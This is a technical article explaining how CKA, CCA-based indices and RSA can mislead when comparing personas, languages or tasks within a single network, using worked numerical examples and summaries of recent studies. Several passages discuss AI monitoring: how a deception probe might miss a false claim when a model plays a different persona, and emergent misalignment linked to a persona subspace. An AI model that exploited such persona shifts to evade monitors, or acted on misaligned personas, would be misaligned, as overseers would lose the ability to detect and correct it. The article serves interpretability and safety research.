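# Biases of CKA, SVCCA and representational similarity analysis when comparing roles within one network

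## Roles, paired activations and how the three indices are computed

A representational similarity index is a number that summarises how alike two sets of neural-network activations are, where activations are the values a network's neurons take while it processes an input. The three families in common use are centered kernel alignment (CKA), canonical correlation analysis (CCA) with its descendants SVCCA and PWCCA, and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience. Researchers designed these indices to compare separate systems, such as two networks with different starting weights, or a network and a brain. More recently, researchers have applied them within a single network that does several jobs, to judge whether the jobs share a representation. The scores can be misleading in this setting, mostly for reasons visible in the formulas.

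A role is a condition under which a network runs with its weights fixed, such as a persona, a language, a system prompt or a task. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, gave Meta's chat model Llama 3.1 8B four system prompts (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation): an empty one, one asking for a helpful AI assistant, one for a liberal Democrat and one for a conservative Republican. A multilingual model also performs two roles when it reads a sentence in English and then its translation in Swahili. In *HiUni* (2026), the roles are image tasks. One vision encoder and one Transformer process both the images the model must interpret and the noisy images it must turn into pictures, and the tasks diverge only at the output.

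Researchers have different reasons for asking whether two roles share a representation. For personas, the main reason is monitoring. Developers watch for deception or harmful intent with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on activations. Kozlowski and colleagues point out that this kind of monitoring assumes a concept has the same representation in every context. If a model represents a claim as false while it plays the default assistant and as true while it plays a more sympathetic character, the probe will miss the claim. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines the related question of whether a persona changes only what the model writes or also its internal representation of truth. For languages, researchers usually hope that something the model learned in English, such as a refusal, will carry over to Swahili, and a common representation would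 be one reason to expect that. For images, the question matters for model design. *HiUni* uses one backbone for both interpretation and generation, whereas *UniFork* (2025) argues that the two tasks benefit from different patterns of alignment with text across the layers, so a fully shared backbone may force a compromise.

### What "share" can mean

People who say that two roles share a representation may have quite different claims in mind.

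One claim, about location, is that the roles use the same neurons or the same directions in activation space, where a direction is a weighted combination of neurons. This claim is easy to state within one network because neuron 7 is the same unit under either persona. Subspace overlap measures it directly, as the share of one role's variance that lies in the directions the other role uses.

Another claim is that two roles share an arrangement, meaning that items that lie close together under one role also lie close together under the other. Neither a shared arrangement nor a shared location implies the other. A network could arrange a thousand words in the same pattern under two personas while using separate neurons for each, or it could use the same neurons for two unrelated patterns. CKA, CCA and RSA all measure arrangement, but each defines it differently.

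Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, make a similar distinction for pairs of networks. Under weak alignment, one network's activations equal the other's after an affine map, that is, a linear map plus a constant shift. Strong alignment requires individual units to match, up to reordering and rescaling. They prove that weak alignment at two adjacent layers implies strong alignment when both networks are minimal solutions to a sufficiently hard task. The theorem doesn't cover one chat model under two personas, which is not a pair of minimal solutions to one task, so an analyst can't use it to infer location from arrangement in that case.

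The most ambitious claim is that the same internal components cause the behaviour in both roles. Similar activations do not establish this. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that altered the keys and values a language model stores for its attention layers, in order to induce a persona. Two of the interventions aligned the activations to about the same degree but led to different vocabulary diversity and different amounts of persona-typical wording. The result covers one fixed set of interventions, which limits how far it generalises, but it is enough to show that alignment does not guarantee the same behaviour.

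Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves a similar result about learning instead of behaviour. When a network trains on an example, the change to its output layer is the product of the incoming activation and the prediction error. Suppose two tasks feed identical activations into that layer but have answer labels that do not overlap. Their errors then fall on different outputs, so the updates are orthogonal. CKA, RSA and SVCCA take only activations as input, so they give the two tasks the same score as a task compared with itself. Sweeney also tested this on classification tasks that had identical prompts and differed only in the word that stood for each class. Using a measure based on activations alone identified the best source task for transfer 20% of the time, which is chance, while using one that included the errors identified it 66.7% of the time.

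### From inputs to two matrices

All three indices compare two activation matrices, X for role A and Y for role B. To build them, the analyst presents the same n items to the network under each role and records the activations at one layer. Each matrix has n rows, one per item, and d columns, one per neuron. ("Neuron" here includes the coordinates of the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a Transformer adds its output.) Row i of X and row i of Y must refer to the same item. The indices are meaningless without this paired design because they all compare how the same items vary in the two matrices.

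The persona experiment is a full-scale example of the procedure. Kozlowski and colleagues took the 10,000 most common English words and placed each in five short prompts, such as a request to define the word or to say what it brings to mind. They ran every prompt under all four system prompts, recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, and averaged the five vectors into one vector per word and role. They saved every fourth layer and concentrated on layer 24, three quarters of the way through the network, after a sweep had shown that persona-consistent representations form only in the second half. Removing stop words and a few reserved terms left 9,493 words, so each role has a table of 9,493 rows and 4,096 columns. The researchers used the tables to compare directions of meaning, such as good–bad, between personas, but the same tables could be used directly to compute CKA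 or RSA.

Pairing is harder when the roles need different inputs. For languages, an item is usually a sentence and its translation, so "the same item" means the same content, and the quality of the translation affects the measurement. For image tasks, *UniFork* describes generating images from 500 text prompts, then giving those images back to the same model with a request for a one-sentence caption. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) instead uses CKA to compare text features with generated-image features for 5,000 captioned photographs, so row i holds a caption in one matrix and its picture in the other.

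An input normally consists of many tokens (words, word fragments or image patches), and each token has its own activation vector at every layer. The matrix holds only one vector per item, so the analyst must either choose a token, often the last, or pool, usually by averaging over tokens. This choice can change the size of the effect considerably. Kozlowski and colleagues tried both options when measuring how the cosine similarity of pairs of semantic axes changed between their liberal and conservative personas. The pattern of differences was almost the same either way, with a correlation of 0.95, but the average difference was 0.099 at the last token and 0.048 after averaging over all tokens outside the system prompt.

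### Centring, covariance and the Gram matrix

The analyst first centres each matrix by subtracting each column's mean over the items, so each neuron averages zero within each role. Centring X and Y separately also removes any constant offset between the roles. From here on, X and Y denote the centred matrices.

Two square matrices summarise a centred matrix X. The d × d covariance matrix, XᵀX/(n−1), shows how each pair of neurons varies together over the items. The n × n Gram matrix, XXᵀ, contains the inner product of each pair of items' activation vectors. This product is large and positive when two items deviate from the average in the same way, and negative when they deviate in opposite ways.

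A principal direction is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance of the items along that direction. The items vary most along the first principal direction, and each later one captures the most variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. Each principal direction has a list of n scores, one for each item, measuring how far along the direction that item lies. After rescaling to unit length, these lists of scores, u₁, u₂ and so on, are the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix. The similarity indices compare the scores between roles, not the directions, which lie in the space of neurons.

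Most layers have thousands of neurons but far fewer directions that carry much variance. The participation ratio expresses this as an effective number of dimensions:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The ratio is k if k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, compute it without finding eigenvalues, by squaring the sum of the Gram matrix's diagonal and dividing by the sum of the squares of all its entries. Unlike the paired design, their matrix has one row for each of 1,000 personas, so the ratio measures how varied the model's personas are, not whether two of them share anything. At the last layer of Qwen3-235B, the ratio was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model. Adding the same vector to every persona, or multiplying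 them all by the same factor, would leave the ratio unchanged. The drop therefore reflects a change in the shape of the cloud of personas, which a uniform shift towards a darker character could not have produced.

### Linear CKA

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA as a way to compare networks. CKA measures how similar every pair of items is within each matrix, then compares the two tables of similarities, which avoids comparing neurons with neurons.

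In practice the analyst forms the two centred Gram matrices, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, multiplies them entry by entry, and adds up the products. Division by (n−1)² gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC, which Gretton and colleagues had proposed in 2005 as a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. HSIC grows with the scale of the activations, so the last step divides it by the geometric mean of each matrix's HSIC with itself. The factors of (n−1)² cancel, leaving

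CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when one Gram matrix is a positive multiple of the other. The numerator looks different from the recipe because of an algebraic identity: summing the products of the two Gram matrices gives the same number as squaring the inner product between every column of X and every column of Y and adding up the squares. For wide tables with few items the Gram route is cheaper, and for long tables with few neurons the column route is.

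Kornblith and colleagues also rewrite the score in terms of principal directions. Let λᵢ and uᵢ be the variances and score lists of role A, and μⱼ and vⱼ those of role B. Then

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / ( √(Σ λᵢ²) · √(Σ μⱼ²) )

Each term measures how well the items' scores along one direction of role A match their scores along one direction of role B, weighted by the product of the variances along those directions.

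CKA can also use other kernels in place of the plain inner product, most commonly the RBF kernel. Its value falls towards zero as two items move apart, so it gives more weight to close neighbours. RBF and linear CKA gave similar results in most of the 2019 experiments. "CKA" alone normally means linear CKA.

The case for CKA relied on a test with a known answer. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a convolutional network from different starting weights and, for each layer of one copy, looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA found it 99.3% of the time, PWCCA 11.1%, and SVCCA at most 15.1%. These results are evidence about matching layers across networks, and there is no comparable known answer for two personas in one model.

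### CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of the neurons in X and a weighted sum of the neurons in Y whose values over the items correlate as strongly as possible. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. The search then repeats, with each new weighted sum required to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same matrix. This gives ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on, in decreasing order, until the smaller matrix has no directions left.

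No actual search is necessary. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, set out the standard solution. Let A be the covariance matrix of X, B the covariance matrix of Y, and C the cross-covariance matrix XᵀY/(n−1). The canonical correlations are the singular values of

A^(−1/2) · C · B^(−1/2)

The inverse square roots rescale each role's activations to variance 1 in every direction, after which the original variances do not affect the result.

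CCA returns a whole list of correlations, and a similarity index needs one number. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, gives two standard summaries: the mean of the ρᵢ and the mean of their squares. In the notation of the previous formula, the mean of the squares is

(1/p) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩²

where p is the number of directions in the smaller matrix. These are the inner products that appear in CKA, without the variances λᵢ and μⱼ.

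Before running CCA, *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) applies a singular value decomposition to each matrix to find its principal directions, and keeps the top ones until they explain 99% of the variance. It then runs CCA on what remains and reports the mean correlation. The paper justifies the extra step with a thought experiment, in which a representation with 50 dimensions is compared with two larger ones. Each larger representation has 200 dimensions, including the original 50, but the other 150 are noise in one and useful in the other. CCA with the original gives 50 correlations of 1 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Discarding low-variance directions first removes the noise, which makes the two cases distinguishable.

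The 99% rule is ambiguous. The main text of the SVCCA paper applies it to variance, but the formula in the appendix sums singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. Suppose a role has one direction of variance 100 and one of variance 1. The larger direction explains 99.01% of the variance, so the rule in the text keeps only that one. The singular values are in the ratio 10 to 1, so the larger makes up only 91% of their sum and the appendix formula keeps both directions.

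Morcos and colleagues objected to the plain mean, because it counts every canonical correlation equally. They had compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and found that many of the correlations kept changing long after the network's performance had settled. They took those directions to be noise. Projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA, therefore replaces the mean with a weighted average:

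PWCCA = Σ αᵢ ρᵢ / Σ αᵢ,  with  αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ lists the items' values on the i-th canonical direction of X, and xⱼ, the j-th column of X, lists one neuron's activations over all items. A canonical direction gets a large weight when many neurons of X resemble it. The weights come from X alone, so exchanging the two roles can change the score. In a synthetic test with a known shared signal and added noise dimensions, the plain mean fell quickly as noise increased, SVCCA fell more slowly, and PWCCA stayed nearly level.

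### RSA

Representational similarity analysis is older in this use than the other tools and was developed for a different problem. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) wanted to relate brain recordings to computational models. They found that this required matching the units of the model to the channels of the recording, such as single cells or the small volumes of a brain scan, and that such a correspondence is hard to define. They proposed comparing tables of dissimilarities between activity patterns instead of comparing the patterns directly.

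Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, break the procedure into three steps. The first is to obtain an activity pattern for each item, which in a neural network is a row of the activation matrix. The second is to compute the dissimilarity of every pair of items, which gives a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). A popular measure is the correlation distance, 1 minus the Pearson correlation of the two patterns across neurons; Euclidean distance is another. The third is to correlate the two systems' RDMs, using only the n(n−1)/2 entries on one side of the diagonal because an RDM is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal. Many analysts use Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranks of the distances and so does not assume that distances in one system are proportional to those in the other.

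RSA and CKA are closely related, since both reduce each role to an n by n table and then compare the tables. The squared Euclidean distance between two items can be computed from the Gram matrix as the sum of their two diagonal entries minus twice their inner product. The methods differ in how the tables enter the final comparison, and the differences are large enough to see in a very small example.

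### Three items and two neurons

Take three words, two neurons and two roles, with these activations:

| Item | Role A, neuron 1 | Role A, neuron 2 | Role B, neuron 1 | Role B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 5 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| tax | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| river | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The column means are 3 and 2 for role A, and 4 and 6 for role B. Subtracting them gives the centred rows (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, −1) for role A and (2, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1) for role B.

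For CKA, the inner products of these rows form the Gram matrices:

| | Role A: nurse | tax | river | Role B: nurse | tax | river |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 4 | 0 | −4 | 5 | −2 | −3 |
| tax | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| river | −4 | −1 | 5 | −3 | 1 | 2 |

Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 20 + 0 + 12 + 0 + 1 − 1 + 12 − 1 + 10 = 53. The squared entries add up to 76 for role A and 58 for role B, so linear CKA is 53 / √(76 × 58), or about 0.80. The diagonals of the same tables add up to 10 and 8, so the participation ratios are 10²/76 = 1.32 and 8²/58 = 1.10. A single direction has most of the variance under both roles.

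For RSA with Euclidean distance, the distances under role A are √5 = 2.24 between nurse and tax, √17 = 4.12 between nurse and river, and √8 = 2.83 between tax and river. Under role B they are √10 = 3.16, √13 = 3.61 and 1. In the same order the ranks are 1, 3, 2 for role A and 2, 3, 1 for role B, and Spearman's correlation between them is 0.5. Pearson's correlation of the distances themselves is 0.36. (Correlation distance would be useless here, since a correlation across two neurons can only be 1, −1 or undefined.)

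The same twelve activations thus give 0.80, 0.5 or 0.36, and each value is correctly calculated. CCA would give exactly 1, because two neurons span all the variation that three centred items can have.

### Tools for systems whose neurons do not match

All three indices can compare two systems without a known correspondence between their neurons. Morcos and colleagues turned to CCA because two networks have no neuron-to-neuron alignment, and Kriegeskorte and Kievit recommend dissimilarities for the same reason when one of the systems is a brain. For two roles of one network, the correspondence is exact and already known, but none of the formulas above uses it.

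### A running example

The indices can be compared on equal terms in a simple artificial case. Two roles of one network each have 101 principal directions. One direction has variance 100 and is shared, so each item has the same score on it under role A as under role B. This direction might track word frequency, for example. The other 100 directions have variance 1 each, and an item's scores on them under one role are independent of its scores under the other. There are enough items that chance correlations are negligible.

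The total variance in each role is 200, half of it along the common direction. The participation ratio is 200² / (100² + 100 × 1²) = 40,000 / 10,100, or about 4, although the representation has 101 directions. The roles share less than 1% of their directions but 50% of their variance. The description specifies how the items' scores relate between the roles but not which neurons carry them, so the 100 independent directions of role A may occupy the same part of activation space as those of role B or an entirely separate part.

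## Rotation and centring: what the indices discard although the roles share neurons

CKA, CCA and RSA can't show which neurons carry each role's directions in the running example, because all three discard that information early in the calculation. They also discard any constant difference between the roles, which can matter a great deal within one network.

### Rotating one role

To rotate a role's activations is to multiply its matrix by an orthogonal matrix Q, one for which QQᵀ is the identity. (This definition includes reflections and the reordering of neurons.) The cloud of items moves to other neurons, or to mixtures of neurons, and keeps its shape. The Gram matrix of role B after a rotation is

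(YQ)(YQ)ᵀ = YQQᵀYᵀ = YYᵀ

Rotating one role's activations doesn't change linear CKA or RSA with Euclidean distance, because both depend only on the Gram matrices. CCA is invariant to a wider class of changes, since any invertible linear map of one role's neurons leaves the canonical correlations unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues list PWCCA as the exception in this family, because its weights depend on individual neurons.

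RSA is sensitive to rotation with correlation distance but not with cosine distance, although *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes it as sensitive with both. Cosine distance depends only on inner products and lengths, which rotation preserves. Correlation distance first subtracts each pattern's mean over the neurons. This removes the pattern's component along the direction in which all neurons are equally active, and a rotation can move variance into or out of that direction.

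*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) uses an example with 200 items and 64 artificial neurons. Five underlying variables, spread over all the neurons with a little noise, determine the activations. Raju splits the neurons at random into two halves, computes an RDM from each half and correlates the two. The average correlation over 30 splits is 0.903, so a random half of the neurons contains nearly the whole arrangement. Raju then rotates the activations so that each principal direction lines up with a single neuron. CKA between the original and rotated versions is 1.000, but the correlation between halves drops to −0.008, because a few neurons now carry almost all the structure and a random half includes only some of them. Anyone planning to probe or switch off a subset of neurons would need to know which version they had.

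Kornblith and colleagues had good reasons to want this invariance. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so two networks can compute the same function with their neurons shuffled. When the starting weights have no preferred direction, training is also as likely to produce a rotated solution as the original one, at least if the rotation stays fixed throughout. The directions a network uses are therefore partly an accident of its starting point, which a comparison of two networks should ignore. Two personas of one chat model have the same starting point and the same weights, so any difference in the neurons they use is a fact about the model.

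### Removing the constant shift

Centring removes any constant offset between the roles before CKA and CCA compare them. Euclidean RSA removes it without a centring step because it uses differences between items, so a vector s added to every item cancels: (xᵢ + s) − (xⱼ + s) = xᵢ − xⱼ.

A constant offset between activations has no interpretation across networks, because their neurons do not correspond, but within one network it is the average effect of changing the role and can control behaviour. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, showed this in XLM-R, a model that predicts masked words in 100 languages. At a single layer, they shifted the activations for text in one language by adding another language's mean activation and subtracting the original language's. This alone raised the share of predicted tokens that belonged to the other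 language's vocabulary. When they also projected the activations onto the other language's subspace, that share rose from 10% to 47%, and the share in the original language fell from 75% to 21%.

Some research on personas studies only such offsets. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) represents each role by a single vector and applies principal component analysis to between 377 and 463 of these vectors, depending on the model. Between 4 and 19 components account for 70% of the variation among them. Centring each role separately before comparing them would delete this whole "persona space", and the CKA could still be 1.

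### Three worked examples

Let Z be a table of scores for many items on ten independent variables, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Let W be a second table of the same kind, unrelated to Z.

Suppose two roles hold the same activation pattern Z in different neurons. Role A holds it in neurons 1 to 10 and role B in neurons 11 to 20, with all other neurons at zero in each role. Both Gram matrices equal ZZᵀ, so CKA is 1. The Euclidean distances between inputs are also identical, and all ten canonical correlations between the active neurons are 1. Subspace overlap is 0, because none of role A's variance lies in a direction that role B uses.

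Suppose role A holds a pattern Z in neurons 1 to 10, and role B holds an unrelated pattern W in the same neurons. With unlimited items, CKA, the canonical correlations and the correlation of the RDMs are all 0, but subspace overlap is 1. A developer who took the CKA of 0 as proof of separate representations might suppress role B's ten directions and expect role A to survive, but this would also remove all of Z.

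Role A holds Z in neurons 1 to 10. Role B holds Z in the same neurons but with 6 added to neuron 1, a shift of six standard deviations. After centring, the matrices are identical, so every index is 1. Subspace overlap is also 1, because it too measures variance around each role's mean. But a linear probe can place its threshold halfway between the two means, three standard deviations from each. If the activations are normally distributed, the probe then classifies the role correctly 99.87% of the time.

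| Example | CKA, CCA and Euclidean RSA | Subspace overlap | Accuracy of a linear probe for the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern, other neurons | 1 | 0 | at most 75% |
| Unrelated patterns, same neurons | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Same pattern, shifted | 1 | 1 | 99.9% |

The linear probe in the top row reaches only 75%, even though the roles have no active neuron in common, because both roles average zero on every neuron and so there is no difference in means for it to use. It does best by putting its threshold just to one side of zero on one of role B's neurons, which classifies all of role A's items correctly but only half of role B's. A non-linear classifier that checked which ten neurons were active would be right every time. Low linear probe accuracy for the role is therefore not evidence that the roles share a location.

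### Principal angles and subspace overlap

The most direct way to keep the shared neurons in the comparison is to measure the angles between the directions the roles use. The analyst chooses k orthonormal directions for each role, usually the top principal directions, and writes them as the columns of a matrix, U for role A and V for role B. The singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces spanned by these columns. The smallest angle is between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, the next is between the closest pair at right angles to those, and so on. For example, a floor and a wall share a line and are otherwise perpendicular, so their principal angles are 0° and 90°.

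Researchers summarise the angles differently. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) averages the squared cosines, while *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages the cosines themselves. Two subspaces at 45° in every direction score 0.50 by one rule and 0.71 by the other. Neither average takes account of how much variance each direction carries. Subspace overlap, as a share of variance, does:

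overlap of A in B = ‖XV‖² / ‖X‖²

The variance-weighted overlap equals the mean squared cosine when role A's directions all have equal variance, which they don't in the running example. If the high-variance direction is the same for both roles and the other 100 are in separate neurons, the variance-weighted overlap is 50% and the mean squared cosine is 1/101, about 1%. If all 101 directions coincide, both measures are 100%. CKA, CCA and Euclidean RSA each give the same value in both arrangements.

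An overlap also has to be compared with the level expected by chance. Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected mean squared cosine of k/d, which is tiny for a few directions but not for hundreds. K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, compared 256 directions learned from the changes that a fine-tuning adapter makes to Gemma-2-9B with 256 directions from a dictionary of the base model's features. The angles averaged about 74°, slightly smaller than the mean of about 77° for random subspaces of that size in a space of 3,584 dimensions. K took the 74° average as confirmation that the two subspaces are substantially separate, but they are slightly closer than chance, so the result gives no reason to think that the adapter avoids the base model's directions.

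Overlap above the level of random subspaces is only weak evidence that two roles share directions, because real activations concentrate in particular parts of the space. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) adds a comparison with subspaces from independently trained models when it compares how two languages represent answers. A comparison with another contrast in the same network is even more informative. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B the same response after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as careful. The differences between the activations defined a four-dimensional persona subspace for each of four subject areas. The mean overlap between areas was 0.513, or 657 times the random level of 4/5,120. But subspaces for writing style, built the same way, overlapped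 even more, at 0.801, so a large multiple of chance is little evidence of anything specific to personas. The persona directions common to all four areas had an overlap of 0.182 with the corresponding style directions, which is more informative because it shows that most of the persona subspace is distinct from style, though a measurable part is shared.

Nadaf's subspaces also keep the mean offsets that centring removes, because they consist of differences between roles. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* centres its data so that the directions reflect covariance rather than these offsets. Both studies measure overlap between subspaces, but a constant shift affects the result only in Nadaf's.

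An index can also miss a role because of the directions chosen for the comparison. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested methods for identifying which of 30 personas a chat model was playing. They scored each method by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Across three models, linear probes scored between 0.73 and 0.97, and a nearest-neighbour classifier using cosine similarity scored between 0.56 and 0.77. The nearest-neighbour scores rose by 0.10 to 0.14 after projection onto ten directions taken from the probes, but fell slightly after projection onto the top ten principal directions. The directions that distinguish personas are evidently not the ones with the most variance, so an overlap computed from top principal directions may leave them out. *Arithmetic in the Wild* avoids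 this problem by comparing subspaces identified by their causal effect on the model's answers.

### Following neurons and probes across roles

A simpler measure correlates each neuron's activations under role A with its activations on the same items under role B, then averages over neurons. A high average means that the same neurons respond to the same items. A low average is ambiguous. In the example with unrelated patterns, the correlation is 0 although the roles use the same neurons. In the example where the roles use different neurons, it is undefined because every active neuron is constant under one of the roles. As with any correlation, constant shifts do not affect the measure.

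Probe transfer is closer to what developers want to know when they monitor a model. The analyst trains a probe on role A to predict some property of the items, such as whether a statement is true, and applies it unchanged to role B. If the probe succeeds, role B carries the property along a direction the probe already uses. A constant shift between the roles moves all of role B's scores by the same amount, which preserves the ranking of the items but can put them all on one side of the threshold. It is therefore safer to report a correlation or an AUC alongside the accuracy.

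*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on Gemma-3-27B with seven personas. The study derived each persona's preference scores from the model's choices between pairs of tasks, then trained a probe on that persona's activations to predict them. Because two personas may have similar preferences, the baseline for each transfer of a probe from one persona to another was the correlation between their preferences. The clearest case is the evil persona, whose preferences correlate at −0.146 with the default assistant's. A probe that only reproduced the assistant's preferences should therefore score about −0.146 on the evil persona, but the assistant's probe scored +0.243. All 42 transfers between different personas beat their baselines.

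This is good evidence that the personas share some preference information, but the sharing is partial. The assistant's probe reached about 0.87 on the assistant's own preferences, far above its score on the evil persona. In 28 of 30 pairs of non-assistant personas, predictions resembled the preferences of the persona that supplied the probe more than those of the assistant. Transfer from one persona to another differed from transfer back by a median of 0.19. Training on four personas instead of one, with the number of tasks held at 2,000, raised average transfer from 0.49 to 0.71.

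The probes' weights would have given a different impression, since their average cosine similarity between personas was only 0.09. Gilg and colleagues rightly warn against reading this as a sign of different features. When many neurons carry correlated information, two probes can extract the same signal from different combinations of them.

Failure to transfer is harder to interpret. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) points out that a probe may have learned cues specific to its training data, and so can fail on new data even when the model represents the property there too. Gilg and colleagues found almost no transfer (−0.10 and +0.05) between the default assistant in Qwen-3.5-122B and a sadistic persona they had trained into the weights. Training may have created a partly separate preference structure, as they suggest, but one fine-tuned model can't show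 that this happens in general.

### When a probe reads the format

Probes trained to identify the role itself have a further weakness, because roles usually come with different text. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States*, examined an extreme case. They gave Qwen3-14B problems from a deductive, an inductive and an abductive benchmark, 250 from each. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. They then used regression to remove the part of the activations predictable from the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%.

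They conclude that format explains the entire separation, but the regression can't show that much. Each type of reasoning came from exactly one benchmark, so removing the benchmark's identity also removed any linear trace of the reasoning type. They also steered the model along the directions that separate the types, and this did not have significantly more effect than steering along random directions (p = 0.286). That result supports their conclusion but doesn't prove it. They do establish that the probe's perfect accuracy was not evidence of distinct reasoning, because the probe could have achieved it by recognising the benchmark.

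Changing the system prompt poses the same problem, because the role and the wording change together. The 99.9% in the shifted example would be compatible with a model that only encodes which prompt it was given. Nadaf's design helps by keeping the response tokens identical, so only the preceding prompt differs. Gilg and colleagues used a separate text-embedding model as a control. Their preference probe rated harmful tasks 4.52 points below benign ones under the default assistant, but 1.15 points above them under the evil persona. A probe on the text-embedding model, given the same conversations, still rated harmful tasks lower. The wording alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the reversal, although the reversal occurred only in Gemma and only when they read the probe at the end of the model's reply.

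### Removing one role's directions from another

Cross-role ablation tests whether a role depends on particular directions. The analyst estimates the directions from role A, removes them from the activations while the network performs role B, and measures the damage. In the example with unrelated patterns, removing role A's directions destroys role B because both roles use the same ten neurons. In the example where role B has the same pattern in other neurons, role B is unaffected. The test therefore shows whether the two roles depend on the same directions, but not whether they use them in the same way.

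Chang and colleagues ran the complementary test, projecting one language's activations onto another language's subspace and so keeping only that subspace's directions. The subspaces had a median of 335 dimensions out of 768. The model's word predictions became much worse when the subspace was centred on the other language's mean, but centring it on the original language's mean caused only moderate damage in the middle layers. The languages therefore largely shared the same directions, and much of their apparent separation came from the difference between their means. An ablation that accidentally shifts the mean can thus wrongly suggest that the subspaces are separate.

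A random subspace of the same size is an essential control, because removing any large set of directions may harm a network. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, 0.0% of answers were broadly misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the removal. Removing a random subspace of equal size had no effect. Removing the persona subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the subspace is not specific to broad misalignment.

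Successful decoding cannot replace such a test. In Gemma, adding the assistant's preference direction to one task and subtracting it from the other moved the average probability of choosing the favoured task from about 0.05 to 0.95 across six other personas. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted preferences slightly better than in Gemma, but steering with it had almost no effect in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks.

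### The case for ignoring rotations

Defenders of CKA can reply that location matters only if a later part of the network treats the locations differently. In the example where role B repeats role A's pattern in other neurons, suppose the next layer applies the same weights M to neurons 11 to 20 as to neurons 1 to 10. It then computes ZM under either role, and everything downstream is identical. Subspace overlap is 0 although the two roles have the same effect downstream, so CKA, which is 1, better describes what the network does.

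A more general argument holds that directions have no meaning of their own. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, uses a few lines of code to show that if a layer's activations are rotated by Q and the weights applied to them by Qᵀ, the output does not change. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for compressing language models, applies such rotations to whole Transformers. They work because RMSNorm, the usual normalisation step, divides an activation vector by its length, which a rotation preserves. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they fail with the older LayerNorm because it subtracts the mean over the coordinates and so singles out one direction, as correlation distance also does.

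The symmetry is narrower than CKA's invariance, though. *ARO* (2026) states that every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream must rotate together. Such a rotation moves role A and role B by the same Q, which leaves principal angles and subspace overlap unchanged. CKA also ignores a rotation of role B alone, which the network's fixed weights do not compensate for. The symmetry is an argument against correlating each coordinate of the residual stream with itself across roles, since the result depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. This objection does not apply to neurons inside a Transformer's feed-forward layers, because each passes separately through a non-linear function, which ties the computation to those axes.

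Han's experiments show that a model's activations can match the original's geometry even when its later weights can't use them. Han damaged a language model and then trained it to restore its internal geometry, until CKA with the original reached about 0.99. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, remained 100 to 10,000 times higher than the original's. When Han instead trained the damaged model to match the original's outputs, it regained its abilities, but CKA stayed low.

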